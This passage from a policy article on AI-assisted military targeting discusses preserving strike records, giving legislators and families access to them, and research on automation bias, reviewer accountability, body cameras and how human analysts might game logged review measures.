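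A British public inquiry led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave has examined allegations that special forces unlawfully killed Afghans during night raids between 2010 and 2013. It heard that in 2016 military police investigating the raids had told special forces headquarters to leave a computer server untouched until they could copy it. Before the police arrived, staff permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from it. Whether they meant to hide evidence is disputed.

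A legal hold is therefore not enough if the unit under investigation controls the only copy. Depositing hashes externally would have revealed that files were missing, but it could not have restored them. The military should send a full encrypted copy of the records of a lethal strike to an office outside the command within hours of the strike, before anyone has a reason to delete them.

Even sparse records helped in the British case. A former senior officer at special forces headquarters told the inquiry that he became suspicious in 2011 after reading the unit's own reports, because the number of people killed seemed high compared with the number of weapons recovered. That comparison needs only two figures for each raid. An inspector could check targeting software in a similar way, for example by comparing the number of "weapons workshops" destroyed with the number that later showed any sign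 of weapons.

### Who can see anything?

American legislators have asked for the report of the Minab investigation but, as far as is publicly known, have not received it. The 25 senators, including the three sponsors of the Senate bills on targeting records, asked for the complete report, an unclassified version for the public, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike, all by 20 July. Republicans have also complained. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, said Congress had not received enough information, Associated Press reports.

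The senators requested the investigator's findings but not the underlying logs, so they could not tell if the report left out an embarrassing warning. Few members of Congress have the time or staff to read targeting data, so a technically qualified inspector working for them would be more useful than more files. The Pentagon's inspector general can often obtain classified material, but federal law lets the defense secretary block an investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The secretary must then give Congress the reasons.

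Journalists depend on leaks, lawsuits and evidence from the ground, which can take years and tend to cover the most notorious strikes. Families usually see nothing. Three kinds of access could improve on this, and each raises a different secrecy objection.

| Access | What the recipient would learn | Secrecy objection | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for a cleared inspector | The whole record, including the screen and rejected recommendations | One more person could leak sources and methods | Reading on military premises; a log of every file opened |
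| Public statistics | Recommendations, approvals, bypassed warnings and confirmed harm | An enemy could estimate the pace and error rate of targeting | Broad totals, published after a delay |
| Summary for families | Who carried out the strike, what the military thought it was hitting, why it was wrong, and what it offers | Details could expose an informant or the age of the imagery | Plain causes without sources or names |

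Full access is the only one of the three that lets anyone check a record in detail, and the secrecy objection to it is fairly weak. The military already shares such data with analysts, contractors and lawyers, so one more cleared reader adds little risk. A bigger problem is getting the inspector's findings published. The general who investigated Minab presumably saw far more than any outsider, yet nine months after the strike officials had told the public almost nothing. The inspector would need the right to publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date, perhaps six months after the strike. The military could remove specific secrets but not delay the whole summary.

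Statistics could reveal a pattern without exposing any single target. If the Pentagon had to report that commanders bypassed, say, 600 warnings about old intelligence in the first week of a war, legislators would know what to ask about. The enemy would also learn that some American intelligence was out of date, but that is less sensitive a year later, so delaying the report would avoid most of this risk. The totals would be only as accurate as the findings behind them, as the official casualty counts from Somalia showed.

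A summary for families needs to reveal the fewest secrets, since people in the neighbourhood already know which building the bomb hit. For the invented building, the military could say that it had mistaken a repair garage for a weapons workshop, that it had relied on an old image when a newer one was available, and that it had since changed the screen. An enemy would learn something about the software's weaknesses, but much less than from the full record. If even the cause is secret, the military could still admit that it carried out the strike and that the dead were civilians.

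Families have little reason to trust a summary written by the force that killed their children. The inspector could check the original record against the hash that an outside body received at the time of the strike, then compare the summary with that record and sign a statement that the two agree. The families would still have to trust the inspector, but they would no longer have to rely on the command alone.

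Delivering the summary may be difficult too. Some families in Minab feared retribution for speaking out, and Iranian authorities reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. Private contact from the American military could endanger these families. Publishing the summary in Persian and letting a neutral organisation handle compensation claims would be safer for them than asking each family to come forward.

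## Would reviewers decide more carefully if they knew they were being recorded?

Supporters of decision records hope that reviewers will check more carefully if they may have to answer for an approval. If analyst 118 had expected questions about the invented building, the analyst might have spent five minutes on the review instead of 42 seconds, long enough to open last week's image. The record would then prevent some mistakes as well as help people investigate them.

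Recording could also do harm. Analysts may learn to complete the form instead of studying the target. The record may protect the institution by placing the blame on whoever gave the final approval. Recording may slow urgent decisions or deter people from writing down their doubts.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can be strong even when people know the machine makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map markers. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

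The aid failed to mention six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82 percent when it was 94. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still gave more correct responses, 89 against 84. Targeting software could likewise improve a unit's average performance while making its analysts worse at noticing the software's errors.

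Experienced reviewers are misled less often by wrong suggestions, but they still make many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers.

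Reminding people of the stakes doesn't solve the problem either. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone mission judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians, then received a random opinion from an AI. Although the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children, participants usually changed their answer when the AI disagreed.

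Liel and Zalmanson suggest in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* that social pressure is one reason people follow wrong AI advice. Many of their 1,445 crowd-workers did so on simple image tasks, perhaps because an employer's software seems to carry the employer's authority. A decision record could add to this pressure if analysts thought agreeing with the official system would be easier to defend later.

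### Does having to answer for a decision help?

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on this question, again with students on a flight simulator. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. An analyst who has to answer mainly for clearing the queue might not become more careful.

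*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

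The evidence from professionals is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style accountability on pilots in automated cockpits and found that imposing it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in an after-the-fact analysis, and these pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

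The most useful recent experiment is a July 2026 trial with 96 physicians, reported in Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Each physician received ten written cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answer.

| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
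|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician bears all of it | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder appears when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility had almost no effect, which suggests that recording a reviewer's name in a log may not be enough to make them more careful. The reminder, by contrast, raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, with an interval from 4.3 to 20.7. The fall in accuracy under shared responsibility could be due to chance, but those physicians' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well. That is a warning for targeting, where an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each assume that another has done the checking.

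Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu caution that people may tire of the reminders. The method also depends on the reviewer making a judgement first. For the invented building, the analyst would have to label the image before seeing the words "weapons workshop". If the analyst and the software made the same mistake, no reminder would appear.

It also matters whether reviewers know who will read the record. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review of earlier research that found accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide but don't know who their audience will be. An analyst who expects only the commander to read the log, and knows the commander wants quick approvals, has a reason to approve quickly. The analyst might think more carefully if the reader will be an unknown inspector.

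*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is the registration of an experiment that may provide better evidence on AI advice. The experiment tests whether people rely less on a forecasting tool when they are accountable for its errors, and it is due to end in December 2027.

### Police officers with cameras

The largest test of recording people at work comes from policing. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, then used police records to track both groups for at least seven months. Officers largely followed their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

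The main analysis covered 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts. The intervals below are calculated from the trial's standard errors.

| Yearly events per 1,000 officers | Estimated effect of cameras | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | −97 to +245 |
| Civilian complaints | +57 | −23 to +137 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | −671 to +415 |

All three intervals include zero, so the trial found no clear effect. It can't rule out a small benefit, but it makes a large fall in the use of force unlikely. The figures for force came from the officers' own reports. If cameras made officers report more of the force they used, the trial could have missed a real decline, though Yokum and colleagues think a large hidden effect is implausible.

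They suggest that bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have changed behaviour as much as recording can, although body cameras also had no effect at night, when fewer other cameras were likely to be filming. Officers without body cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which could have hidden a difference between the two groups. Officers may also have stopped noticing their cameras.

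Analysts at a terminal would probably get used to recording too. An officer who uploads 665 videos a year can reasonably expect nobody to watch most of them, and an analyst who reviews hundreds of recommendations a week has even more reason to expect the same. Records will therefore probably improve decisions only if somebody regularly reads a sample and asks about it.

### Blaming the last person to click

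*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

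The operators had made mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Workers had also followed instructions to test valves and document the tests in a way that saved the managers time and money. An accurate log of the operators' actions that night would have left out all these other causes.

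A log of the invented building could mislead in the same way if it left out the lowered threshold and the undated picture. If the commander had also assigned one analyst to a queue meant for three, a log that recorded only clicks would make the analyst's resulting haste look like carelessness.

A full record is probably the analyst's best defence. An institution can blame a junior analyst even if there is no log, and a partial record is dangerous if the analyst's actions are the only ones recorded with a name and a time.

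### Slower decisions and hidden doubts

Most logging is automatic, so any serious delay would come from reviewers taking more care. If each of a thousand reviews a day took one more minute, the unit would need about 17 extra hours of work a day, or about one and a half more analysts on twelve-hour shifts. That extra work seems justified for targets that can wait. When a missile launcher is about to fire, a minute's delay could get people killed, and a reviewer who fears an inquiry may take that minute unnecessarily.

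The evidence on this burden is limited. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them that an interview would follow. The two halves did not differ significantly in how heavy they felt the workload was, but the group was too small to rule out a difference. If recording made police officers passive, they might make fewer arrests for disorderly conduct. In the Washington trial, cameras produced no clear drop in these arrests, but the interval is wide enough to include a considerable change.

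Fear of blame could also distort decisions. Inquiries usually follow strikes, so a worried analyst might reject every doubtful target, including real launchers. Another might approve a doubtful building without recording the doubt.

AI advice may make reviewers less willing to admit doubt, even when nothing is recorded. In one study from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could not consult an AI withheld an answer about 36 percent of the time. Those who could consult one withheld answers much less often, although they were just as free to decline. A targeting screen should therefore offer "uncertain" as an ordinary choice that sends the case to another reviewer without penalizing the first. Confidential interviews would also let analysts admit doubts, but too late to stop a strike.

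### Can students and police officers stand in for soldiers?

Experiments on students and crowd-workers can show that a tendency exists, but not how large it would be in a targeting cell, because the participants have little training, face no enemy and have no career at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The drone-mission experiment was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets.

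Soldiers also work under orders. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, military officer cadets felt less in control of their actions than civilians did when they disobeyed an order, even to help someone. If a unit treats the software's list as close to an order, rejecting a target may be harder for a soldier than for a student. But soldiers also learn the law of war and are used to superiors examining their work.

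Police officers are a better comparison in some ways, because they are armed professionals who sometimes decide under pressure. But they usually meet the person they may harm, who can complain afterwards. An analyst reviewing a recommendation sees a building from above, and the people inside may die without knowing that anyone reviewed it.

Skitka's simulator sessions were also short, with a little over an hour of flying, whereas an air campaign lasts weeks. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and that in earlier experiments an authority figure was present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then gradually reverted. A military should measure the effect on its own reviewers over several months before relying on any laboratory result.

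### How reviewers can game the measures

If a commander starts judging analysts by a number in the log, they will find ways to improve the number without improving the check.

| Recorded measure | How to satisfy it without checking | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave the window open | Whether the analyst catches known errors |
| Sources opened | Click every tab | Ask the analyst to mark the decisive detail in an image |
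| Written reason | Paste a stock phrase | Compare the reason with the images |
| Share of targets rejected | Reject a few at random | Have someone else recheck the rejections |

Review time is a weak measure of review quality, even when nobody tries to manipulate it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their answer was right or wrong, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. A statistical model that allowed for other differences between people linked more time with better answers, so review time still belongs in the record as a clue for investigators. But if a commander required two minutes per target, many reviewers would soon take just over two minutes simply to meet the requirement.

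The form can also bias the reviewer's choice. Some of Beck's participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. For targets, wrongly approving a building is usually worse than checking it again, so rejecting should not take more work than approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree.

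Reviewers filling in a form may give more weight to whatever fits into its boxes. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that targeting software may reduce the weighing of civilian harm to a calculation. If the form has a box for the number of expected deaths but no space to question the estimate, a completed record may make the decision look more careful than it was.

### Checks that are harder to fake

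Random re-review, as in the comparison of versions A and B, has the advantage of using real cases. The second analyst has to work separately from the first. In another experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews working together were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow wrong instructions, so a second signature on the same screen may add little. Re-review before the strike can also prevent a mistake, but it takes time when the unit may have least to spare.

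Planted test cases have a known answer, which real targets often lack. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a targeting system could occasionally propose a building that inspectors know to be a clinic. A reviewer who clicks through every tab without looking would approve it. *The extended hollowed mind* suggests measuring how often people correct such deliberate errors, how long they spend checking and how good the evidence they consult is.

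The danger of this method is that a fictional target could reach a pilot. The system would have to withdraw each case as soon as the analyst responded, and independently block it from any strike order leaving headquarters. Analysts might also dismiss a strange but real target as a test. Planted cases suit training and quieter periods better than the middle of an offensive. Reviewing fifty planted cases a day, at ten minutes each, would take one reviewer more than eight hours.

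The results should serve mainly to correct the causes of missed errors, not to punish individuals. An analyst who misses far more planted errors than colleagues on the same shift may need training. If the whole shift starts missing them after ten hours, the commander should shorten the shift.

Neither method shows who created the conditions for a mistake. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace overreliance to technical design and organisations as well as users. The record should therefore name the people who approved the screen without image dates, set the quota, decided how many analysts would be on duty and lowered the threshold. Each target's record can link to these decisions.

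There are far fewer of these design decisions than target approvals, so recording them would take little effort. Accountability may also work better with designers, because they usually have weeks to consider a choice such as leaving the date off a picture, while an analyst with a long queue may want to be careful but not have time.
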